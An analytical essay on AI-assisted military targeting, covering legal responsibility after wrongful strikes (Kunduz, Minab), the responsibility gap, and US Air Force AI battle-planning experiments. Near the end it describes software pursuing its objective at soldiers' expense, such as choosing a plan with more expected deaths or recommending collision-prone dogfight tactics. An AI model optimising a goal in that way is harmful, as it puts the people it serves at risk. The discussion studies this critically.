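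Even those who reject the superior orders defence would probably excuse the pilot who was given only a coordinate. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein defended the Nuremberg tribunal's "no defence" position all his life, according to Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). But the states that took this position in the Rome negotiations still accepted that a relevant mistake of fact could excuse a soldier. The dispute over Article 33 therefore makes little difference to a soldier who honestly believed that a school was a barracks.

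Walker-Munro accepts that service members may presume an order is lawful, but he says they must seek clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they get none, follow the law of armed conflict. He also wants them to learn how AI systems interpret data and reach recommendations, and to be able to take reasonable steps to validate the output before anyone issues an order. Where possible, people should compare the output with observations from the ground, the air or satellites.

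Only headquarters can do most of this work. The crew over the bridge had tried to look and failed, and they could not order a satellite image or send someone to the town. The controller had requested a visual check for a reason, so the crew could have asked headquarters what had replaced it. After the failed check, they saw one vehicle start to move north and MANDELA recommend an attack, but neither showed whether there were civilians on the bridge. On the facts in the story, the crew probably had no duty to refuse, but they had enough reason to ask what had replaced the check. Friendly troops were several kilometres away, so they had time to ask.

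Walker-Munro compares trust in AI with the trust passengers place in an autopilot they don't understand. The comparison is limited because people soon notice when an aircraft flies badly, whereas a system that selects the wrong people may appear to have worked perfectly. He also acknowledges that past reliability doesn't guarantee future performance.

Another proposal would require commanders to disclose when AI helped select a target. Soldiers could then ask for an independent check, and officers would find it harder to blame the machine. But the crew in *Striking Blind* already knew AI was involved because the name MANDELA appeared beside every red track, and this reassured them. While headquarters hesitated, the officer controlling the drones told herself that MANDELA had information they lacked. If AI helps select nearly every target, the label will also no longer help anyone decide which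 orders to question.

Headquarters would help crews more by disclosing the date of the newest evidence, whether a person has seen the target, and any check it wanted but did not get. These facts would help a crew spot weak orders, whether the mistake came from software or a clerk. An order with "last confirmed 2019, no visual check" at the top might have made someone hesitate over Minab too. However, disclosure could make secret sources easier to identify, and crews might query too much in a fast-moving battle. Commanders could reduce both problems by giving only a date and a yes or no, and limiting questions to a short period before planned strikes.

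The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, noted in 2026 that published Australian doctrine had not yet set the standard a commander must meet when approving a strike recommended by AI. Without that standard, a pilot can't easily tell whether her commander has checked the recommendation well enough.

### What a doubtful service member can do

Asking the person who gave the order is the quickest option. Under US Army doctrine, soldiers who think an order may be unlawful should find out what was intended, for example by asking whoever issued it to clarify. A question such as "When did someone last see this building?" may solve the problem without any talk of refusal.

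The legal risk depends partly on when the order must be carried out. According to an army guide in the *Sourcebook*, a soldier who says he will disobey an order that is to be carried out later has not yet committed the offence. If the order requires immediate action, he commits it by refusing and making no move to comply. A pilot who sees the old photograph at a briefing three hours before take-off therefore has time to raise it safely. If the order is "engage now" over the radio, the pilot may have only a few seconds, and a question could look like a refusal.

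Soldiers who question orders also risk their careers. Major Hering said his question about nuclear launch orders ended his career, although nobody had ordered a launch. A captain who has seen something similar happen to a colleague may stay silent even if the law would protect her for asking.

A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the United States, can say whether the law permits an attack on a barracks. Army doctrine recommends legal advice when the question is complex and there is time. But sound advice about attacking a barracks doesn't help if the building is a school, as it was at Minab. The lawyer also normally advises the command and doesn't represent the pilot, so a soldier who may face charges needs a defence lawyer.

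An inspector general investigates complaints about misconduct and mismanagement in the armed forces. US law prohibits reprisals against service members for making protected complaints, though a supervisor can still punish them in less obvious ways. An investigation takes far too long to stop an attack planned for the same night, but it can examine a pattern that no single order would show. For example, a navigator could file a complaint if she noticed that her squadron had received outdated target data every week for months.

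Outside lawyers can give a soldier independent advice. The Orders Project, which began in 2020 and joined the non-profit National Institute of Military Justice in 2025, doesn't give legal advice itself but connects service members with experienced lawyers. However, the most important facts about a planned strike are usually classified, so the soldier may be unable to share them with an outside lawyer. The Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), written by activist lawyers, warns that a civilian lawyer is very unlikely to be able to give a definite answer about a particular order. It says the only way to find out is to obey or refuse and wait for a court's decision.

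A court may not examine every belief behind a soldier's refusal. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal. The judge barred that defence, ruling that sending soldiers to war was a political decision, and Watada eventually left the army with an other-than-honourable discharge. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) describes this as a gap between the legal limits on a government's use of force and the rules for its soldiers. A pilot who objects to one target has a more concrete case than Watada did, but she still needs evidence that a court can examine.

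### The American dispute over unlawful orders

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress published a video urging military and intelligence personnel not to follow illegal orders. One of them, Senator Mark Kelly, is a retired Navy captain. President Trump accused the six of seditious conspiracy and treason. Maurer (2026), a former army lawyer, recounts the dispute in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*.

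The Pentagon censured Kelly in January 2026. The following month, federal prosecutors in Washington failed to persuade a grand jury to indict the six (The Week, *Judge blocks Hegseth from punishing Kelly over video*). On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon temporarily barred Defense Secretary Hegseth from punishing Kelly (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The government appealed later that month (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment*, 2026), and the judges who heard the appeal appeared to lean towards Kelly (Bloomberg Government, *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*).

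The case concerns a retired officer's freedom of speech, so even a complete victory for Kelly would not give a serving pilot more freedom to refuse a strike. The case may still affect whether she questions one. A junior officer who sees the Pentagon try to punish a senator for repeating a basic rule of military law could reasonably conclude that raising the rule herself is risky. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

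The dispute intensified over American attacks on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. On 2 September 2025, a second strike killed two survivors of the first. CNN and The Washington Post reported in November that Hegseth had ordered the force to kill everyone, and Hegseth called the reports fabricated. Maurer argues that if Hegseth gave that order, the admiral in charge should have disobeyed it, because shipwrecked men are plainly no threat. The case closely resembles that of the *Llandovery Castle*.

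It is harder for the person who fires to judge whether the first strike on a boat is legal. Most of the legal experts Maurer cites consider the campaign illegal. But a drone operator would have received the order through the chain of command for an apparently military mission, and would have had to rely on others to identify the people on board and provide the legal justification for an attack. Maurer thinks the illegality would not necessarily be obvious to someone without legal training.

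In December the senior lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave guidance on responding to a "patently illegal" order, according to AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond*, which relays a CNN report. Maurer told CNN that leaders who are confident that an order is unlawful should disobey it and report it through the chain of command. That advice is sound for the order to kill survivors, but a pilot with an old photograph isn't yet confident that the order is unlawful.

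No American military statute or regulation defines an unlawful order. Maurer wants Congress to define one and to make it an offence to give or obey one. Under his proposal, soldiers could not presume that an order is lawful merely because a senior officer gave it, the task is routine or they trust the commander. A soldier ordered to strike the thousandth target from a trusted AI system would probably have all three reasons to presume the order lawful. The definition alone would not help that soldier discover that a barracks had become a school. Maurer's most useful proposal for that problem would require leaders to take reasonable steps to confirm that orders they give or receive are lawful when there is substantial uncertainty, including getting legal advice where practicable. Congress would have to make clear that this includes uncertainty about the facts. Maurer does not expect Trump to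 sign such a law.

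## Who is held responsible after a wrongful strike

If a pilot bombs the wrong building believing it is the right one, someone further up the chain of command may deserve more of the blame. Outsiders can rarely tell who, because armed forces seldom publish what each person knew. The United States published an inquiry, with names and many details blacked out, after one of its aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. People chose that target, with no reported help from AI.

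### The hospital in Kunduz

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. The Taliban had seized the city on 28 September, and American special forces were holding a police compound there with Afghan troops. On the night of 2 October an Afghan unit planned to raid a government building about 500 metres away. An AC-130 gunship, which circles a target and fires from its side, flew in to support them. Major General William Hickman, who led the inquiry, gives his account in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

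The Afghans gave the Americans the correct coordinates, according to an official summary quoted by KPBS (2016), and an air controller on the ground radioed them to the gunship. When the crew entered the coordinates, their sensor pointed at an open field 329 metres from the intended building. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the aircraft's system had malfunctioned. According to Hickman, the crew had moved away to avoid a threat from the ground, and their sensors were less precise from there.

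The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital. They asked the controller whether this was the target, and about 15 seconds later he said yes, although he couldn't see it.

When the gunship moved back over the city, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, the correct one. He told the crew he wanted to be "100% sure" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged this but told the controller only that the coordinates led to a field, and asked for a description. The Afghans, speaking through an interpreter, described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the real target's only vehicle gate was on the south. The crew decided that the hospital was the target.

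They also questioned the controller's order to "soften the target". The navigator didn't know what that meant, and the controller explained that they should destroy anything that might impede the Afghan troops. Shortly before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building, and he did. Hickman criticised the controller's vague language and the navigator's leading questions. If the navigator had asked what shape the main building was, the controller would have had to find out.

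The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act. They fired 211 rounds in half an hour. Doctors Without Borders staff began telling American officials 11 minutes after the first shot, but the firing continued for another 19 minutes. Hickman counted at least 30 dead, and Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

Several people each knew something that could have prevented the attack.

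| Fact | Who knew it | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates led to a different compound | The gunship's crew | The ground commander and the controller |
| Nobody on the American side on the ground could see the target | The ground commander and the controller | The gunship's crew |
| The Afghan convoy was still about 9 km from its target and not under fire | The gunship's crew | The ground commander |
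| The building was a hospital | Several headquarters, and at least 35 people who had received its location by email | The gunship's crew |

The ground commander requested the strike because he thought the Taliban had pinned down the convoy. He had heard gunfire from the direction of the target, and an Afghan officer had passed on a request to "strike now".

The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without its usual maps and briefing. It then lost the data link through which headquarters was trying to send the hospital's location. A minute before the first shot, a crew member radioed the coordinates of the building the crew was about to hit. The coordinates matched the hospital's, but nobody at headquarters acknowledged the message.

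### Sixteen people and no trial

Hickman found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander both failed to distinguish a military target from a protected one, and that both had a duty to know what the compound was. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

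Commanders considered action against 16 people. The penalties included removal from command, written reprimands, formal counselling and retraining. According to PBS (2016), those disciplined included a two-star general, and nobody faced a court martial. Meinie Nicolai of MSF objected that armed groups can't escape responsibility simply by ruling out intent to attack a hospital (The Intercept, 2016).

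Her objection has some merit even under American law, because neglect of duty is a military crime that does not require intent. Prosecutors could have considered such charges without calling the attack a war crime. The senior commanders chose administrative penalties because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed.

The most senior people were also difficult for the inquiry to examine. Hickman had instructions to tell his legal adviser if he needed to examine the conduct of anyone who outranked him. In a video call three days before the strike, Campbell, who outranked Hickman, had sharply questioned officers about retaking the city. One of them came away believing that failure was not an option. Campbell later decided which of Hickman's findings to accept. He approved criticism of several headquarters for poor planning and risk management, but rejected other findings as unrelated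 to the "proximate cause" of the strike. The published copy blacks out the rejected findings, so outsiders can't judge whether he was right to reject them.

### An AI recommendation in the same chain

Suppose a program on the gunship had combined the coordinates with the Afghans' description and labelled the T-shaped building "objective, 0.91". Suppose also that everyone else had acted as they did in 2015 and the hospital had still burned.

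Like the pilot sent to bomb a supposed missile depot, a sensor operator who honestly believed the label would lack the intent and knowledge that prosecutors must prove for the war crime of attacking civilians or a hospital. In Kunduz, the operator became suspicious because the coordinates didn't match the building the crew had chosen. A program that displayed only its best match would have hidden that discrepancy, and he might not have voiced a doubt. If the program had also displayed the second compound at 0.88 and he had ignored it, prosecutors would have some evidence that he accepted a risk.

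Failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime. But Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures before that strike so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the people who chose the target had not at least accepted the risk. That conclusion seems too quick, because an old database entry that nobody questioned may show only carelessness. Prosecutors would still need evidence that a particular person noticed the danger.

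A commander who orders an attack on people she knows to be civilians is guilty because of her own order. She can also be held responsible for crimes her subordinates commit, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that she had effective control over the forces, that she knew or should have known they were committing or about to commit crimes, and that she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. They must also show that the crimes resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

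Article 28's "should have known" standard applies to a commander only if her subordinates committed a crime. If the crew honestly believed the software's label, there may be no crime, and a commander who used unreliable software may not be liable under the article. Hickman used similar wording when he wrote that people at every level "either knew, or should have known" where the hospital was, but knowing a building's location would not by itself establish command responsibility.

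A commander might know that her software is often wrong without knowing which recommendations are wrong. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, any given strike has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, but the chance of at least one wrong target in 40 strikes is about 98.5 per cent. The Rome Statute counts a result as intended if the person knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The law is unsettled on whether a court should apply this test to all 40 strikes together, as prosecutors would want, or to a single strike, as the defence would want.

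A software developer is even less likely to have the intent that a war crime requires. To convict an engineer of assisting one under the Rome Statute, prosecutors would normally have to show that she acted for the purpose of helping the crime happen. Selling a program that sometimes misidentifies hospitals as barracks doesn't meet that test.

Victims might try to sue the company instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not. A company could lose this protection by hiding poor test results for towns. Disclosing those results would strengthen its defence and make it harder for a commander who used the program in a town anyway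 to defend that decision.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke an international obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions before an attack, but does not have to prove that a particular soldier was guilty. The state then owes reparation. Using AI does not change the state's responsibility, since the people who bought, configured and relied on the program were acting for the state.

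State responsibility fits a failure spread across many people better than criminal law does. But lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. Victims also have few places to bring a claim, because states are usually immune in foreign courts and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

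### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that AI would leave nobody to blame in *Killer Robots* (2007). He was writing about future weapons that would choose their own targets, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will make choices that its designers and users can't fully predict or control.
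3. It would be unfair to blame the designers for those choices, particularly if they had warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target.
4. It would be unfair to blame the commander, because her orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
5. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

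Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise. Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that military hierarchies already divide responsibility among people who control different parts of an operation, and could do the same for autonomous weapons. A commander doesn't choose where every artillery shell lands either, but if she chooses to fire a gun with a known spread near a village, she is answerable for taking that risk even though she did not aim at the house that was hit.

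Sparrow anticipated the artillery comparison. He thought that holding the commander responsible would become less fair as weapons became more autonomous, because their decisions would be less and less her own. But she can be at fault for deciding to use a weapon even if it chose the target. Suppose tests show that a system picks the wrong target once in 50 attacks in open desert and once in five in towns. If she sends it into a town without any other check, she is responsible for taking an unreasonable risk, whether or not she knows which attack will go wrong.

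This reply works for foreseeable errors. But if engineers tested the system well, the commander used it only where it had performed reliably, and the system still attacked a hospital for a reason nobody could have expected, it would be hard to blame anyone. People sometimes make blameless mistakes in war too, and we don't usually call war unjust because of them. Sparrow's argument would be more troubling if such errors became common, though a commander who knew this could foresee more of them.

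The problem is less severe with decision-support systems, since a person accepts each recommendation. However, the critics' reply concerns moral responsibility, and a commander can deserve blame for a careless choice without having committed an international crime. The same difficulty had already arisen after the Kunduz strike, when investigators identified the errors and many of the people who made them, but no one was tried.

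### Blame on the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

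One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Much of the public blame fell on the operators, although the display they relied on didn't show the valve's actual position.

Elish draws on a small number of accidents, so her work shows a pattern but not how often it occurs. Kunduz fits the pattern only partly, because the gunship's crew and the ground commander made serious errors of their own and discipline reached a general. But an inquiry that considers only the proximate cause of a strike will tend to focus on the people closest to it. If a program had labelled the hospital, investigators could easily have named the sensor operator's failure to reject the label as the proximate cause. Perhaps nobody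 would have asked who tested the program at night, or who decided that it should show one match instead of two.

A rule that a human must approve every target can make unfair blame more likely. It lets an inquiry attribute each decision to a named operator, even if that person had 20 seconds and no evidence beyond the system's recommendation. Giving operators more time and information would make it fairer to blame them and would probably prevent more errors.

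### Paying without proving fault

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed a way to compensate victims without finding a guilty person. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She wanted states to be strictly liable for the serious violations of the law of war that these weapons cause, so a state would have to pay even if nobody proved it had been careless. Many legal systems hold the owners of dangerous industries liable in a similar way.

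After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid an estimated 170 affected people between $3,000 and $6,000 each and provided $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital, according to Stars and Stripes. The payments to people therefore totaled roughly $0.5 million to $1 million. Such payments are voluntary, and the state that makes them also decides how much to pay for a death or an injury.

Strict liability would give victims a legal claim to compensation, so they wouldn't have to rely on voluntary payments or obtain secret evidence about who made which mistake. It could also give armies a financial reason to test software properly. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and a government is unlikely to accept an independent tribunal while it is still fighting. Some families also want an admission of what happened more than they want money.

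Another difficulty with limiting the scheme to autonomous weapons is that victims would first have to show that one had been used. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. That version would cost states far more, and they would be harder to persuade, but a family's claim would not depend on what software was involved.

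### The strike nobody could trace

An American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. The United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified as al-Rawi.

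When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody had recorded the use of AI, because an investigator would then find no indication of it in the file whether or not a program had picked the target.

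Airwars, which has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Al-Rawi's family received a condolence letter that did not explain how he died. His brother said the family received no payment.

To decide who is responsible, investigators need to know whether the operator saw a warning, whether the commander knew the program's error rate, and what the developer had disclosed. Without a record, they can't answer most of these questions. Lawfare argues that the problem in the Minab strike is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not whether that process included AI. That may well be right about the cause, but investigators still have to know what the software contributed before they can tell who relied on it and whether that was reasonable.

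The Kunduz inquiry had much better evidence because the gunship had recorded its video and radio traffic. Investigators could hear the sensor operator's doubt and establish that the navigator never passed it on. They also replayed a garbled message and found that the transcript had attributed it to the wrong speaker. Without the recordings, they would have had to rely on statements, including a crew member's assurance that the crew knew "with 100% certainty" they were looking at the right building.

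An independent person still needs to examine a recording. On the night of the strike, an officer from the gunship's own command reviewed the recording with a military lawyer and thought the crew had followed the correct procedure. Hickman reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same recording.

A useful record of an AI recommendation would include the program's version, the data it used and the date of the newest item, the score and alternatives shown on the screen, the threshold in force, and what the reviewer opened before approving. Bo suggests that tamper-resistant logs, including ones based on blockchain, could help investigators. Such logs would make entries harder to alter later, but would not help if nobody had logged the second compound.

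Some of this is already practical. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven's image recognition, said his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence produced with AI. Staff could copy it into the target folder and the record of the strike. More detailed logs would take up storage and could reveal secret methods if they leaked, but they would still be worth keeping, with limits on who can read them.

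### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had been building a system for recording and learning from civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the objectives.

Some of the problems were old. Offices had struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee of senior officials overseeing the plan didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The evaluators found no evidence that the committee had met again by September 2025. In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the army secretary each proposed closing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on preventing harm. Hegseth had announced no decision by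 April 2026, but many of the centre's staff and leaders had left or moved to other work.

The army also stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm after three of five planned test releases. The database was due to start working on 1 October 2025, and the centre needed it for three of its nine purposes under federal law. The army stopped funding instructors for "red teams" too, which challenge assumptions about a target. A red team in Kunduz might have asked why the coordinates and the description led to different buildings.

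The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security went further, writing that the department is violating both its own policy and the law. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the review was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The same article reported that the top American commander in the Iran war had said there was no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped, but someone would still have had to investigate each report. The review also mentions no plan for the database to record whether AI had helped select a target, so the database might not have answered the question about al-Rawi.

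The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was obeying the law because it had named a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan and said a review of the policy should finish by the end of 2026. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to make sure the policy works, and left the recommendation open. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers led by Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth that cuts to civilian protection had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties, according to The Intercept (2026).

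## When software assigns the tasks

Investigators could establish who had chosen the target in Kunduz because people had made the decisions and discussed them over the radio. Tracing decisions gets harder when software also picks the weapon, the route and the crew. Armies already use programs that match weapons to targets, and the US Air Force is testing others that write whole plans. If officers start passing these plans on unchanged, the soldiers below them will in practice be following orders generated by software.

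### The Air Force's planning experiments

In April 2025 the US Air Force held the first of its two-week Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes military personnel working with software developers in Las Vegas. Each sprint focused on one small part of the job of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat.

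| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About the same accuracy as people; 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No published figure |

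For DASH 2, six companies and one military team built software to choose the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. The developers first watched crews do this by hand, and at the end crews with the software competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the figures of 16 minutes and eight seconds to the website The War Zone. He also said, in the site's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that some of the software's plans would not have worked, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day.

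Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Checking all 6,000 would take 33 hours even at the 20 seconds per name that one officer in Gaza described, so in practice the software has to rank its own output and people will look at the first few. The department also said that changing one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Engineers can evidently fix some faults quickly, but until they find them, one wrong setting can make a fifth of the plans invalid.

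The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the most impressive result of the series. American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling, jamming and surveillance to support it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, gives no scores for any tool but the best.

Most of the caveats about the experiment come from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of background reading, and people forgot parts of it. The company with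 the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance or the stock of missiles changed.

War brings unfamiliar problems, so the test was fair in that respect. A bigger weakness is that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, and staff had to introduce closed airfields and delays by hand. Weather led to the infrared mistake in DASH 2, so a score of 97 per cent in DASH 3 doesn't show that the tools had stopped making such mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out.

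In May 2026 the Air Force linked several steps in an experiment called MASH, with one program recommending possible actions against a target, another ranking the weapons for each action, and a third adding the supporting aircraft and other help. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking, and that they could now do five or six in an hour. This is one officer's impression, and his team had also had a week's practice. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week, but doesn't say what share of the plans was usable. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was still under way.

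That missing figure matters more for linked tools than for single ones, because each program builds on the last one's output. If each of three steps is right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects errors between steps, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time, the chain's accuracy falls to 73 per cent, and at 70 per cent per step it falls to 34 per cent. The companies' tools also shared one screen. This makes them easier to learn, but an operator who notices several bad plans may be unable to tell which company's program is producing them.

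Henley (2026) reports that the Air Force had completed another two-week sprint by early September 2026, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew. Air Force officers still describe the software as a staff assistant. Ohlund says a battle manager's job is to prepare a menu of options for the general, and he wants computers to do that work. The general can reject every option, but the crew that flies the chosen mission gets only an instruction.

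### What armies already use

Some software of this kind is already used outside the laboratory. When the Maven Smart System ranks weapons for a target, it does much the same job as the tools in DASH 2. Ukraine's GIS Arta, which pairs targets with artillery units, comes closest to assigning tasks to soldiers in combat, although an officer can still review the pairing.

Ukraine has also tried steering its drone crews with rewards. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that units earned points for confirmed hits and could exchange them for equipment in an online store. The government had raised the points for killing a Russian soldier from six to 12. People set the point values and crews choose their own targets, so no machine is in command. But a change in those values can shift thousands of attacks from vehicles to infantry without an order that a crew could question or refuse.

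China's "virtual commander" directed simulated forces in a laboratory, not real troops. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built the program to play the supreme commander in large computer war games, because senior officers were rarely free to take part. The researchers gave it an adjustable personality and limited its memory to imitate human forgetfulness. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the real Chinese military, and the party guards this control so closely that it has little reason to hand it to software.

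### Minotaurs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre pictured people and machines fighting together as "centaurs", with a human head directing a machine's strength. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023), who both questioned whether soldiers' trust in AI is deserved, expect software to do the thinking and people to do the physical work. They think the minotaur, with a bull's head on a man's body, is a better image.

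Their argument starts from robotics lagging behind AI. Computers learned to play chess long before robots could cross a muddy field or clear a building, and AI is still advancing faster. An army can therefore replace the person who ranks targets sooner than the person who carries shells to the gun. Once the software plans well enough, a soldier who ignores its advice endangers everyone nearby, so the advice gradually becomes an order in practice. Armies are also under pressure to let software decide because one that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

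Software already directs people in some civilian jobs. Amazon's warehouse software stores goods wherever it will save time later, so workers couldn't find anything without the handheld device that shows them where to go. Logistics programs set truck drivers' routes, and some automatically penalise drivers for driving badly. Sparrow and Henschke add that many weapons called autonomous are minotaurs too, because people still have to load, repair and maintain them.

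Assigning tasks is harder for software in war than in a warehouse, where nobody hides the stock or feeds it false locations. Sparrow and Henschke recognise part of this problem, and say that machines can't yet command because simulations don't represent real weapons and terrain accurately enough to train them. Their claim that soldiers will seldom contradict an AI also looks weaker than it did in 2023. They relied on research into automation bias, but in later experiments the West Point cadets and the Israeli personnel were more inclined to reject an AI's advice than to follow it blindly.

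Simpson thinks no commander will ever give up the right to issue orders, if only because she would make herself redundant. That is probably true of the formal right, but a captain can keep it and still forward the software's plan forty times a day because she has no time to write a better one. Sparrow and Henschke allow for this. A squad that takes its goals from an AI may belong to a company under a human officer, so whether the machine is in charge depends on which part of the organisation one looks at.

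### A commander that doesn't care

People object that a good commander cares about her soldiers and a program can't. Sparrow and Henschke separate two worries in this objection. The first is that a machine will waste soldiers' lives. Evidence that it loses fewer soldiers than a human commander would should eventually reassure those who fear this. The second is that no machine should ever put a human life at stake, and casualty figures can't resolve that worry because it doesn't depend on how many soldiers die.

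The fear of waste is reasonable, because software pursues whatever goal its designers gave it. AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one. If one plan for taking a hill had a 90 per cent chance of success and 40 expected deaths among the soldiers, and another had an 89 per cent chance and ten expected deaths, a program built like AlphaGo would choose the first. Its designers could make it subtract a tenth of a percentage point for each expected death, and it would then choose the second, by 88 to 86, but somebody has to decide how much to subtract. Human commanders make the same trade-off without writing it down, which is more comfortable but not obviously better for the soldiers.

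Simpson describes simulated dogfights in which an AI beat its human opponent 5–0, often by flying straight at him and firing. Air forces forbid this in training because a collision is likely to kill the pilot. The tactic may be sound for an aircraft without a pilot but terrible for software to recommend to a pilot in the cockpit.

The objection to letting machines risk soldiers' lives at all comes partly from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools. Sparrow and Henschke take this seriously, but point out that human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. This reply works better for volunteers than for conscripts, who do much of the fighting in Ukraine. Despite their reply, Sparrow and Henschke still feel that putting people under a machine's command implies that machines are worth more than people.

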